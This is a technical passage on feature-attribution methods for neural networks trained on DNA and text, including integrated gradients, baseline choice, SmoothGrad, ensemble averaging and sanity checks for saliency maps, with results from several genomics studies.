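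Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should arguably have. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature should get a non-zero score. Gradients break this rule when the output is flat around the input. Two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should also get equal scores, which DeepLIFT does not guarantee. Only path methods always satisfy both axioms and three more: completeness, a score of zero for any variable the function doesn't depend on, and scores that add when networks are added. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values.

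Averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy the same axioms as IG. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that several sets of axioms lead to the same straight-line method, which strengthens the case for it, but that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

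For one-hot data there is a larger gap. The axiom about equal networks covers only networks that agree on all inputs, including fractional ones, whereas two networks can agree on every sequence and differ in between. Add the following term to the AND model:

$$3\,x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2$$

It is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so every real prediction stays the same. But along the straight path it moves 0.5 from the first feature's score to the second's, so the scores become 0 and 1, which still add up to 1. By replacing the 3 with other constants, we could produce any pair of scores with that total. Averaging gradients along a path therefore does not remove the arbitrariness of gradients at a single sequence, and checking completeness or the axioms does not reveal it.

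### Baselines for DNA

The baseline determines what the scores are relative to and which mixtures the network has to process. The table shows this for one position holding a G, with columns in the order A, C, G, T.

| Baseline | Baseline row | Halfway to G | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) | Off the simplex until the end |
| Uniform | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.125) | Inside the simplex |
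| Background frequencies | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.15, 0.1, 0.6, 0.15) | Inside the simplex |
| Shuffled sequence with an A here | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | Along an edge |

The path from all zeros starts with rows that sum to 0 and reaches the simplex only at $\alpha = 1$, while the other three paths stay on the simplex throughout. None of the halfway rows is one-hot, so all four paths pass through inputs that are not sequences. Staying on the simplex removes one source of error, but the network's behaviour between the corners remains another.

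Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the sequence's output. Tiny changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but a map made with that picture as the baseline would show artefacts of it. A black image meets both conditions. For DNA, it is less clear what an absence of signal would look like, and a network may give any output for a table of zeros. If the baseline's output is 0.7 and the sequence's is 0.9, the scores explain only the difference of 0.2, so the baseline's output should be reported with the map.

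Xu, Wei and Li (2022), in *Genome-wide Nucleotide-resolution Model of Single-strand Break Site Reveals Species Evolutionary Hierarchy*, used the background-frequency row, which reflects the overall composition of the human genome, as the baseline for a network that predicts where one strand of DNA breaks. Their maps highlighted individual CpG sites, where a C is followed by a G. A dinucleotide shuffle would have been a poor baseline for this finding because it preserves the number of CpGs. If a network only counted CpGs, it would give the shuffled copy the same output as the original, and the IG scores would add up to zero. A shuffle is more useful to someone who already knows that composition matters and wants to find motifs.

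A single shuffled copy also gives a score of exactly zero to any position where it has the same letter as the original. With four equally common letters, this affects about a quarter of the positions, so users need to average over several copies.

An all-zero baseline can give credit to features that do not help the network choose between classes. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning of DNA Sequences*, Agarwal, Reddy and Anand (2019) trained LSTMs to recognise introns, the stretches that cells cut out of RNA. They computed IG with 200 steps from a baseline of zero embeddings. The maps highlighted GT at the start of the intron and AG at the end, which the team took as confirmation because these are the standard splicing signals. But the team had built the negative examples by searching the genome for a GT and an AG, so these letters alone could not separate the classes. GT and AG may have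 scored highly because the baseline had nothing in their place. With a negative example of the same length as the baseline, they would have scored zero.

### Baselines for text

For text, IG usually works on the embeddings, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a zero vector as the baseline. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance. Other options are the embeddings of the padding token, which fills unused space at the end of a text, and the mask token, which many language models don't have.

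Normalisation layers can cause trouble for a zero-vector baseline. In the earlier example, the embedding (3, 4) produced an output of 0.6, its first coordinate divided by its length. Shrinking the embedding towards zero leaves the output at 0.6 until the layer's constant $\epsilon$ dominates the squared length, so nearly all of the change from 0 to 0.6 happens in about the first thousandth of the path. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001 and is added to the squared length, 300 steps give scores that add up to about 0.025 instead of 0.6. The completeness check would reveal this error, but adding a few more steps would not fix it.

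Shrinking only the word vector and keeping the position vector fixed avoids the problem. With a word vector of (1, 3) and a position vector of (2, 1), the output goes from 0.89 to 0.6 along the path, and IG gives the word a score of −0.29. This is exactly the effect of adding the word, while gradient times input gave −0.16. IG always gives the exact effect when only one token changes along the path, because the other tokens score zero and, by completeness, the scores sum to the change in output.

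### Expected gradients

Instead of relying on one baseline, a user can average IG over many, such as shuffled copies of a sequence or other examples from the data. With 20 baselines and 20 steps, this takes 400 backward passes. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the cost by drawing a baseline and a value of $\alpha$ at random for each pass:

$$\mathrm{EG}_{l,a} = \mathbb{E}_{X',\,\alpha}\Big[(X_{l,a} - X'_{l,a})\; G_{l,a}\big(X' + \alpha(X - X')\big)\Big]$$

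The user chooses how many passes to average, and more passes reduce the random error. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that, with random baselines, the scores add up to the output minus the average output for the baselines.

Baselines drawn from data may already contain some of the features, which changes the result for the toy models. Suppose the baselines are split equally among those with neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both.

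| | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of the baselines | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Score of each feature from a zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of each feature averaged over the four baselines | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The scores now differ. In the OR model, three quarters of the baselines already have an output of 1, so there is little difference in output to attribute. In the AND model, a baseline that has one feature gives the other feature a score of 1. The averages therefore contain some information about interactions that a zero baseline had removed, but interpreting them also requires the average output.

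### A benchmark on realistic DNA

Integrated gradients (IG) should do better than gradient times input wherever the output is saturated. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) found that IG sometimes does worse on DNA.

Earlier simulations had planted motifs at random positions in random DNA. Real motifs tend to occur in particular combinations and places, so the team started with 400-letter stretches of accessible DNA from five human cell lines. They used standard software to find the motifs in each stretch, shuffled the sequence, then put the motifs back in their original positions. They built the negative examples the same way from DNA accessible only in other cell types. Negative sequences could therefore contain the same motifs, so a network had to learn which arrangements mattered.

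For each cell line, Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned two existing networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset. They then ranked the positions in 10,000 confidently classified sequences by the absolute value of their scores and measured how well the ranking separated motif positions from the rest. DeepLIFT tended to do best, followed by ISM. IG, with 20 steps and shuffled baselines, sometimes did worse than gradient times input. Using 10 steps gave nearly identical results to using 20, so too few steps was not the cause.

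They suspect that the straight path causes the problem. When they recorded the logit along this path, it did not move smoothly from the baseline's value to the sequence's value, and sometimes it moved further away from the final value. Completeness still holds when this happens. If the logit climbs from 0 to 5 and falls back to 1, the scores add up to 1, but they include the large rise and the large fall, which may involve different letters. NVIDIA's slide deck *understanding genome regulation with interpretable deep learning* also lists the risk of chaotic behaviour on one-hot DNA among IG's drawbacks.

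DeepLIFT's results fit this explanation, because DeepLIFT runs the network only on the sequence and the shuffled copies, never on mixtures. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and the team offers the explanation as speculation. A more direct test would change only the path and keep the networks and baselines the same.

Prakash and colleagues also suggest that the networks may not use every planted motif. This could explain why ISM came second, since some motifs may have no effect in their context and ISM may be right to give them low scores. It could also explain some of IG's misses, but not the erratic logits.

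The most useful practical result is that shuffled copies of a sequence consistently worked better as baselines than either all zeros or background frequencies. Results improved with more copies, up to about 20 per sequence. The team tested these baselines with DeepLIFT, not with IG.

### Paths through real words

Several methods for language models try to keep the path close to inputs like those the model was trained on. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line between a word and the padding-token baseline with a bent path whose points lie near the embeddings of real words. The method, discretized IG, finds a suitable real word as an anchor, then adjusts the anchor's embedding so that each coordinate lies between the corresponding coordinates of the original word and the baseline. The adjusted point generally no longer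 matches the embedding of a real word.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, choose the intermediate points differently. They report better results than existing methods on almost all of their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that a path through real words can produce sentences with a different meaning from the original. Even if every intermediate point is near a word, the words together need not make sense. Sequential IG therefore moves one word at a time from the baseline to its true embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence unchanged. Enguehard suggests using the mask token as the baseline if the model has one.

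Completeness has a striking consequence here. Only word $l$ moves, so the scores of its embedding coordinates add up to

$$f(X) - f\big(X^{(l \to \text{mask})}\big)$$

Before any rescaling, a word's score in sequential IG is the drop in the output when the mask replaces the word. A single extra run of the network gives this drop exactly, so sequential IG uses more computation to produce the same scores as masking. These scores share the strengths of masking, since the term that shifted credit between the two features of the AND model doesn't affect them. They also share its main weakness, because both features in the OR model score 0, and sequential IG therefore loses the fix that motivated IG. The gradients are useful only for scoring individual embedding coordinates.

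### Mutation-directed integrated gradients

The same reasoning applies to DNA and RNA. Integrating gradients along a path that changes a single letter would reproduce the ISM score exactly, but each substitution would need its own path, so ISM takes less computation. Valencia and Hendrix looked for a compromise that uses one path for all positions.

They first considered plain IG with a uniform baseline and pointed out why it is a poor substitute for ISM. Completeness fixes only the total for a change at every position, and nothing guarantees that an individual score matches the effect of an individual mutation. The uniform row is also not a real sequence. Their alternative, mutation-directed IG, uses a separate baseline for each letter $b$. Let $P_b$ be a sequence of the same length made entirely of $b$, such as GGGG. The path starts at the real sequence and covers only a fraction $\beta$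 of the distance to $P_b$, ending at

$$(1 - \beta)\,X + \beta\,P_b$$

If $\bar G$ is the average gradient along this path, the estimated effect of changing the letter $a_l$ to $b$ works out as

$$\beta\,\big(\bar G_{l,b} - \bar G_{l,a_l}\big)$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is the earlier first-order estimate with averaged gradients in place of the gradient at the original sequence. A very small $\beta$ gives the same ranking as the first-order estimate. A larger $\beta$ covers more of the change from $a_l$ to $b$, but it also moves every other position further towards $b$, so the gradients are computed at inputs less like the original sequence.

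No value of $\beta$ is obviously best, so Valencia and Hendrix tuned it to match ISM on 412 transcripts. The best values were 0.25 for the network trained on both classification and translation, and 0.1 for the plain classifier. Both values give short paths, which suggests that including gradients far from the real sequence made the match worse overall. With these settings the method approximated ISM better than the first-order estimate did.

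They measured the agreement on averaged profiles, which show how strongly mutations in each part of a transcript affect the output across many transcripts. The correlations with the profiles from ISM were:

| Network | Coding RNA | Non-coding RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both tasks | 0.830 | 0.969 |
| Plain classifier | 0.997 | 0.996 |

These figures overstate how well the method scores single variants. Averaging over many transcripts cancels errors, so the network trained on both tasks does well here despite the poor match on individual transcripts described earlier. Valencia and Hendrix recommend the method for finding general patterns or for choosing sequences to examine more closely with ISM.

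They used it that way to search for motifs in about 52,000 training transcripts, with eight steps for each of the four letters. This took just over a day on one GPU, and they estimated that ISM would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. They found start and stop codons that affected the prediction even outside the protein-coding region, a pattern that was less clear in the smaller set of transcripts they had analysed with ISM.

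## Differences between trained models, and averaging

Two copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting weights can predict equally well and still give different maps for the same sequence. *Selective ensembles for consistent predictions* found that attributions changed with seemingly inconsequential random choices in training. *Agree to Disagree*, by Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, found the same in healthcare models with identical architectures. Disagreement between methods applied to one model is a separate problem.

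### Equal predictions, different slopes

As earlier examples showed, two networks can give the same output for every real sequence and still have different slopes there, because training fits their outputs only at one-hot inputs. Fitting the outputs does restrict the slopes indirectly, through the architecture and any penalties on the weights, because the same weights determine both outputs and slopes. The remaining differences in slopes depend on the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

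Two networks can also rely on different features. If GATA and CAGATG always occur together in the training data, one network may learn to detect GATA and another CAGATG. Their maps should differ, because the networks would make different predictions for a sequence with only one of the motifs. ISM can help distinguish the two causes. If the ISM maps agree and the gradient maps don't, the difference probably comes from the slopes. If the ISM maps differ too, as they did for Valencia and Hendrix's plain classifier, the networks respond differently to real substitutions.

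### Training choices that change the maps

Larger random starting weights leave more of the gradient pointing off the simplex. Majdandzic and colleagues (2023) add that penalising this part of the gradient during training can align the network's behaviour more closely with the simplex.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed figures, in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. They trained 390 networks to recognise combinations of planted motifs in 200-letter sequences, and kept the 327 that ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one at least 97 per cent of the time. For each network, they divided the average saliency score at the motif positions by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. A ratio below 1 means that the highest false peaks have a higher average score than the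 motif positions.

| Training | ReLU | Exponential | ReLU, batch normalisation | Exponential, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 2.45 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 0.94 | 2.49 | 0.88 | 2.98 |
| Mixup | 0.75 | 1.93 | 1.57 | 2.46 |
| Penalty on steep weights | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 2.04 |
| Adversarial training | 0.47 | 1.15 | – | – |

The columns refer to the activation function in the first layer. Replacing ReLU with an exponential function there raised the ratio in all 13 comparisons, including some not shown in the table. Accuracy does not reflect this difference, since every group averaged between 0.973 and 0.983 on the ranking measure. Some groups are small, however. Only four standard ReLU networks with batch normalisation passed the accuracy filter, and only three of those trained with mixup.

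Koo and Ploenzke (2021) proposed the exponential layer in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*. Suppose a filter matches a real motif with strength 5 and a stretch of background with strength 2. ReLU passes on 5 and 2, and later layers can correct for the background. The exponential function passes on about 148 and 7. It also greatly amplifies any background that a poor filter lets through, so the network does better if its filters match whole motifs and stay low everywhere else. *ExplaiNN*, a later design for genomics, uses an exponential first layer for this reason. Using an exponential layer requires training a new network, so it can't improve the maps of an existing one.

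Mixup barely changed the ratios, which is more surprising. It trains the network on weighted averages of two sequences, with the same weighted average of their labels as the target. This should constrain the network between the corners of the simplex, where ordinary training leaves it free. One possible reason for the small effect is that mixup blends two whole sequences, so it rarely trains the network in the region where a single letter changes and the rest stay fixed.

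Longer training may also make maps worse, but this hasn't yet been measured. Majdandzic and colleagues (2022) point out that a flexible network can keep fitting the quirks of its training data without losing accuracy on new data, and that the more complicated function that results may have erratic gradients. They trained all their networks for up to 100 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on validation data, so their results don't isolate the effect of training length.

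### A comparison on protein–DNA binding

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning*, compared methods by how much their maps change between equally accurate networks. Their data came from SELEX-seq, a laboratory technique that measures how strongly proteins bind many short pieces of DNA. Here the pieces were 14 letters long, and binding strength was on a scale from 0 to 1. The proteins were eight pairs from the fruit fly, each made up of Exd and a different Hox protein. Hox proteins guide the development of the embryo's segments.

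For each pair they trained four convolutional networks and three small transformers (self-attention networks). The designs differ mainly in how they handle DNA's two strands, which mean that every binding site can be read as two sequences. Some networks received both sequences as separate examples, and others received them joined by ten blanks. One convolutional design shares its weights so that both sequences must give the same output. All seven designs were accurate, and this one did best overall. Networks trained on the raw sequences also beat a linear model, which needs aligned sequences and could use fewer than 42 per cent of the raw ones.

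The comparison of attribution methods used only one pair, Exd-Ubx. Wang and colleagues trained the weight-sharing network with three settings of the learning rate and weight penalties, and the resulting models were almost equally accurate ($R^2$ between 0.980 and 0.985). ISM consistently highlighted the pair's preferred site, TGATTTAT. Gradient times input, DeepLIFT and DeconvNet (a form of backpropagation that passes only positive values back through each ReLU) mostly did too, but occasionally gave negative scores to the TG or TA steps. DeepLIFT ran on a different convolutional network because its software couldn't handle the shared weights.

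They then correlated the maps from the different settings for the 105 strongest-binding sequences that contain TGATTTAT, all with an affinity above 0.7. ISM was more consistent than gradient times input and SHAP (here a relative of expected gradients). The paper plots these correlations but doesn't state them in the text, so it is hard to say how large ISM's lead is. The printed formula also counts one pair of settings twice and omits another, presumably a misprint. This larger comparison did not include DeconvNet or DeepLIFT, so the only evidence on them is a few example maps.

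Their ISM score isn't the usual one. It multiplies each change by the larger of the two predictions:

$$\big(f(X^{(l\to b)}) - f(X)\big)\cdot \max\big(f(X),\, f(X^{(l\to b)})\big)$$

This gives less weight to changes between two weak binders. It should matter little here, because nearly every substitution in a very strong site lowers the prediction. The multiplier is then $f(X)$ for all of them, and a constant factor doesn't affect a correlation.

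ISM's advantage on these data is roughly what one would expect. Three networks that all fit the measurements with an $R^2$ of 0.98 must give similar outputs for most 14-letter sequences, and the single-letter mutants of a strong site are probably among the sequences measured. The ISM scores, which are differences between those outputs, will then be similar too. A reference genome contains few such mutants, so ISM maps from networks trained on one may vary more. Wang and colleagues also don't report applying the mean correction, and some of the variation in gradient times input may come from the off-simplex part that the correction removes.

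A method can give consistent results across networks without being faithful to each one. If the three networks have different slopes, accurate gradient maps will differ too. Wang and colleagues accept that networks with different settings may have learned different things, and say they wanted a method that finds the same biological signals each time.

They then used ISM to study a 74-letter enhancer with three weak Exd-Ubx sites. Laboratory work had shown that the weakness of these sites keeps other Hox proteins from binding. The ISM map gave the sites more positive scores for Exd-Ubx than for the two other pairs they tried, most clearly at the first site. When they replaced the sites with stronger ones, the predicted binding of another pair, Exd-Scr, increased, as it had in embryos. They warn that ISM may be less suitable for DNA with redundant sites, and that eight related protein pairs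 and 14-letter sequences are a narrow basis for general advice.

### Averaging maps over several models

The simplest remedy is to train $M$ networks and average their maps. For signed gradients this has an exact meaning, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average output:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \nabla f_m(X) = \nabla\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m(X)\Big)$$

Averaging the gradient maps of several networks gives the gradient map of their ensemble, the model that averages the networks' target scores. The same holds for gradient times input, ISM and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. It does not hold for saliency maps if absolute values are taken before averaging, because gradients with opposite signs from different networks then no longer cancel.

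How many networks does it take? If the maps of any two networks have a correlation of $r$ and all the maps vary equally, the average maps from two separate groups of $M$ networks have a correlation of

$$\frac{Mr}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

For $r = 0.5$ this gives 0.83 with five networks and 0.91 with ten, so the first few networks provide most of the benefit. *Selective ensembles for consistent predictions* found that, on its key measures, simple ensembling doubled the agreement between attributions on average. Most of the added computation is in training the networks, since each map takes only one extra backward pass per network.

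Majdandzic and colleagues (2023) used such an average in place of the unknown truth when judging maps of real protein-binding data. But averaging removes only what differs between the networks. If two copies of a motif saturate every network, the average map is as blank as the individual maps. An average can also show a pattern that no network uses. If half the networks rely on GATA and half on CAGATG, the average shows both motifs at half strength, as though each network combined the two.

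### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages over inputs instead of networks. It adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the one-hot table $n$ times and averages the gradients of a single network:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G(X + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

With enough noisy copies of the input, the averaged gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at each point is an average over the points around it. Blurring suppresses slopes that change direction over short distances. Noisy copies of an image still look like slightly grainy photographs, but a one-hot row such as (0, 1, 0, 0) might become (0.08, 0.95, −0.12, 0.03), which has a negative entry and sums to 0.94.

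The noise therefore brings in behaviour that a plain gradient never meets. Let $s$ be the sum of one row, $x_A$ its entry for A, and add this term to a network:

$$10\,(s-1)^2\,x_A$$

The term and its gradient are zero for every real sequence, so neither the predictions nor an ordinary gradient map would change. With a noise level of $\sigma = 0.15$, however, $(s-1)^2$ averages $4\sigma^2 = 0.09$, and the estimated effect of changing a letter at that position to A rises by 0.9. The mean correction can't remove this increase, because the increase affects only one of the four letters. Subtracting the mean of the noise from each row would avoid the problem by keeping the sum at 1, although some entries would still be negative.

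SmoothGrad also keeps any slope shared by all the noisy copies. This may be why the mean correction still improved the SmoothGrad maps of Majdandzic and colleagues (2023), which averaged 25 copies per sequence. SmoothGrad doesn't help much with saturation either. In the OR model with both features present, the sum of the two would have to fall from 2 to below 1 for any gradient to appear. At $\sigma = 0.15$, that drop is almost five standard deviations of the sum.

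### SmoothGrad on variant counts

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) tested four methods with and without SmoothGrad on networks that predict height from more than half a million genetic variants. The data came from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. Each input is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) rather than a one-hot character.

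To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and counted how many scored in the top 1 per cent. To measure precision, they trained a network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling genotypes between people. The number of decoys near the top estimates the number of false positives among the real variants there. To measure variability, they trained ten networks and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean. The table gives the median of this ratio over all variants.

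| Method | SmoothGrad | Recall | Precision | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | No | 0.585 | 0.916 | 0.383 |
| Saliency | Yes | 0.588 | 0.917 | 0.413 |
| Gradient SHAP | No | 0.403 | 0.768 | 0.451 |
| Gradient SHAP | Yes | 0.610 | 0.849 | 0.426 |
| DeepLIFT | No | 0.400 | 0.768 | 0.456 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | 0.610 | 0.851 | 0.426 |
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.400 | 0.768 | 0.457 |
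| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.610 | 0.849 | 0.430 |

Reynolds and Pan report that SmoothGrad raised recall by about 0.16 on average, but saliency gained almost nothing and became slightly more variable. Plain saliency had the best composite score, at 0.66. SmoothGrad raised the other three methods from 0.53 to 0.64. A caption in the supplement lists saliency as the most variable method, the opposite of the main text. The most likely explanation is that the supplement uses raw standard deviations, which are larger for a method with larger scores.

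SmoothGrad's gains may come mainly from moving inputs away from the baseline rather than from smoothing gradients. Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all multiply by the difference between a person's count and a baseline, here the most common genotype. For most people and variants, this difference is zero, so the score is zero whatever the gradient. The problem is worst for variants that matter only in people with two copies, because few people have two. Without SmoothGrad, the three methods found 1 per cent of the artificial variants of this kind, compared with 15 per cent for saliency. Adding noise made the differences non-zero, so everyone contributed to the average, and recall for these variants rose to 24 per cent.

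These results therefore apply only partly to one-hot sequences. A count is a single number with no row of alternatives, so noise can't move it off a simplex, and the benchmark doesn't test SmoothGrad's main problem on DNA. Saliency's better result doesn't transfer directly either, since a one-hot saliency map also has to combine several entries per position. The warning about baselines does apply, because shuffled DNA baselines have the same weakness. The variability between trainings is also relevant, because training constrains these networks only at whole-number counts. Scores typically varied by around 40 per cent of their mean.

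### Choosing models whose maps agree across sequences

Someone who has trained many accurate networks can also pick one with clean maps. Nobody knows the right map for real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues (2022) check whether a network highlights the same patterns in many different sequences, as it should if they are real motifs rather than noise.

Their first measure takes the top tenth of positions in each map and counts the six-letter words there. It compares the frequency $p_w$ of each word with its frequency $q_w$ in the sequences as a whole:

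$$\sum_w p_w \log\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

The first measure is zero if the highlighted words are a random sample and grows as a few words dominate. The second measure uses the mean-corrected gradients, averaged over three neighbouring positions. It treats each averaged row as a direction and measures how tightly the directions cluster.

Both measures broadly followed the signal-to-noise ratio on the synthetic data, while accuracy did not. Among the standard networks with batch normalisation, however, ReLU networks scored better than exponential networks on the word measure (1.10 against 0.76), although the exponential networks had much cleaner maps. The second measure correctly ranked the exponential networks higher, but it seems to work partly by distinguishing the two activation functions. Its correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio, calculated from the paper's group averages, is about 0.6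 among the exponential networks and only about 0.1 among the ReLU networks.

Majdandzic and colleagues (2022) also scored 26 existing networks that predict DNA accessibility. The most accurate, whose predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.686, scored 0.257 on the second measure. A simpler network with a correlation of 0.596 scored 0.529, so a user may have to give up some accuracy for cleaner maps. They checked these maps only by whether they looked like known motifs. They also acknowledge that a network that has learned a few motifs well will score higher than one that has learned many, and that a motif whose effect depends on its surroundings can look like noise.

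### Studying the biology and auditing a model

A biologist who wants to know which letters matter to a protein uses the network only as a tool. Differences between trained networks are then a kind of measurement error, so it makes sense to average their maps or choose a network with clean ones. The spread is worth reporting along with the average, because a letter that scores 0.4 in each of five networks has better support than one that scores 2 in one network and 0 in the other four, though both average 0.4.

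Even a stable average attribution describes only the networks, and networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, stress that attribution represents a model's sensitivity, not protein binding or biological function. They recommend testing selected predictions by altering the DNA itself.

An auditor needs to know what one particular model does. Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort patients' notes, and the network relies on the doctor's name. Averaging its map with those of four retrained copies that ignore the name would shrink the name's score to a fifth, and choosing the copy with the cleanest maps would hide the fault. SmoothGrad uses only the hospital's model, but its map describes a blurred version of that model. The auditor is better off removing the name from the notes and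 running the hospital's network again. An averaged map is the right one only if the hospital uses the ensemble. Retrained copies can still show whether the fault is likely to return when the hospital next trains the network, since a fault that appears in all of them probably comes from the data.

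## Testing whether a map describes the model

A map can look right without reflecting what the network did, so users need checks that don't depend on its appearance. The table lists four, ordered by how much computation they need for a DNA sequence of 200 letters. Each can detect a particular kind of failure, but none can prove that a map is faithful.

| Check | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Randomise the network's weights | One more map per sequence |
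| Compare with a second method and with random scores | One more map, or 600 runs if the second method is ISM |
| Delete or restore the top-ranked positions | About 20 runs per curve |
| Plant a known pattern | Training a new network |

### Randomising the weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys everything it has learned, so a map that stays the same can't have depended on that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, did not change however many layers were randomised.

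With gradient times input, the outline of a bird in a photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients behaved the same way.

Multiplying by the input explains this. The product is zero wherever the image is black and tends to be large where it is bright, whatever the gradient. The effect was especially clear for handwritten digits on a black background. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a "3" still legible in the gradient-times-input map of a network fitted to randomised data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that without the multiplication, the maps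 from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did change when the weights were randomised.

With one-hot data, multiplying the gradient by the input only selects the gradient entry for the character present at each position. A map with one score per position therefore contains no outline of the input, and randomizing the model's weights should affect the map much as it affects the gradient.

The problem returns if someone compares the full tables. In DNA, three quarters of the entries are zero in every gradient-times-input map. If a share $q$ of the entries is non-zero and the non-zero values in two maps are unrelated, the rank correlation of their absolute values is still

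$$\frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q) + q^2}$$

For DNA, $q$ is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.97, only because the zeros are in the same positions. For signed values, the correlation is about 0. Anyone who runs this check on sequences should drop the zeros first.

Other kinds of structure can also survive when the model's weights are randomized. In a language model, gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, so tokens with long embeddings tend to keep large scores until the embeddings themselves are random. The architecture can also create structure without training. Adebayo and colleagues show that even a single random convolutional layer produces maps that resemble the output of an edge detector, because the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes a similar effect for SmoothGrad, whose map of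 the bird came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. In DNA, a random filter responds identically to identical stretches, so a repeated motif can get the same pattern of scores at every copy and be mistaken for something the model learned.

Another version of the test randomises the labels, which takes more computation because new networks must be trained. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks were no more accurate than chance. The gradient maps again changed substantially, while gradient times input changed in sign but still showed the shape of the input.

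Failing either version is a good reason to reject a method if the user wants to know what a network has learned. Passing is weak evidence that a map describes the model, because it only shows that the map depends on the weights. A program that gave each position the value of some arbitrary weight would pass. The gradient also passes, yet it gives a blank map for the OR model.

### Comparing with a second method and with random scores

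Comparing a map with one from a second attribution method shows whether a finding depends on the choice of method. The usual measures of agreement are the rank correlation over all positions and the number of top-ranked positions that the two maps share. Random scores give a baseline for both. In a 200-letter sequence, two random sets of 20 positions share two on average, so two maps that share four of their top 20 positions have little in common.

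Random scores also give a baseline for motif recovery. Suppose the sequence has one eight-letter motif, and we take the eight-letter stretch with the highest total score. With a random map, this stretch overlaps the motif about 8 per cent of the time and covers about 4 per cent of it on average.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. On the OR model, for example, the gradient and integrated gradients differ, but each is correct by its own definition. Agreement isn't proof of correctness either, since ISM and the gradient agree on this model but both miss what produced the output.

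### Deleting and restoring positions

A deletion curve uses the network's output to test how well a map ranks positions. The program masks the top-ranked position, then the next, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked sequence and restores positions in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

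The area under the curve reduces each test to one number. If masking four positions in the map's order takes a probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.275. In the reverse order, the probability might go from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, for an area of 0.725. Random orders would mostly fall between these, and a map is useful only if its order gives a smaller area than they do.

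These curves can expose a failure that single substitutions miss. If either of two GATA sites is enough to maintain the output, the output drops only when both are removed. A map that ranks both sites first therefore does much better on this test than a gradient map that gives both a score of zero.

The choice of filler can decide which map does better. Suppose the gradient table for GAT in the earlier sections came from a linear model. Replacing each letter in turn with a row of zeros lowers the output by 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, which are the gradient-times-input scores. Replacing each letter with a random one lowers it by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on average, which are the mean-corrected scores. Each map therefore does better on the test whose filler matches it. Zeros also give gradient times input credit for the off-simplex part of the gradient, which has no effect on real sequences. For DNA, it is therefore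 safer to use random letters and average the results over several draws.

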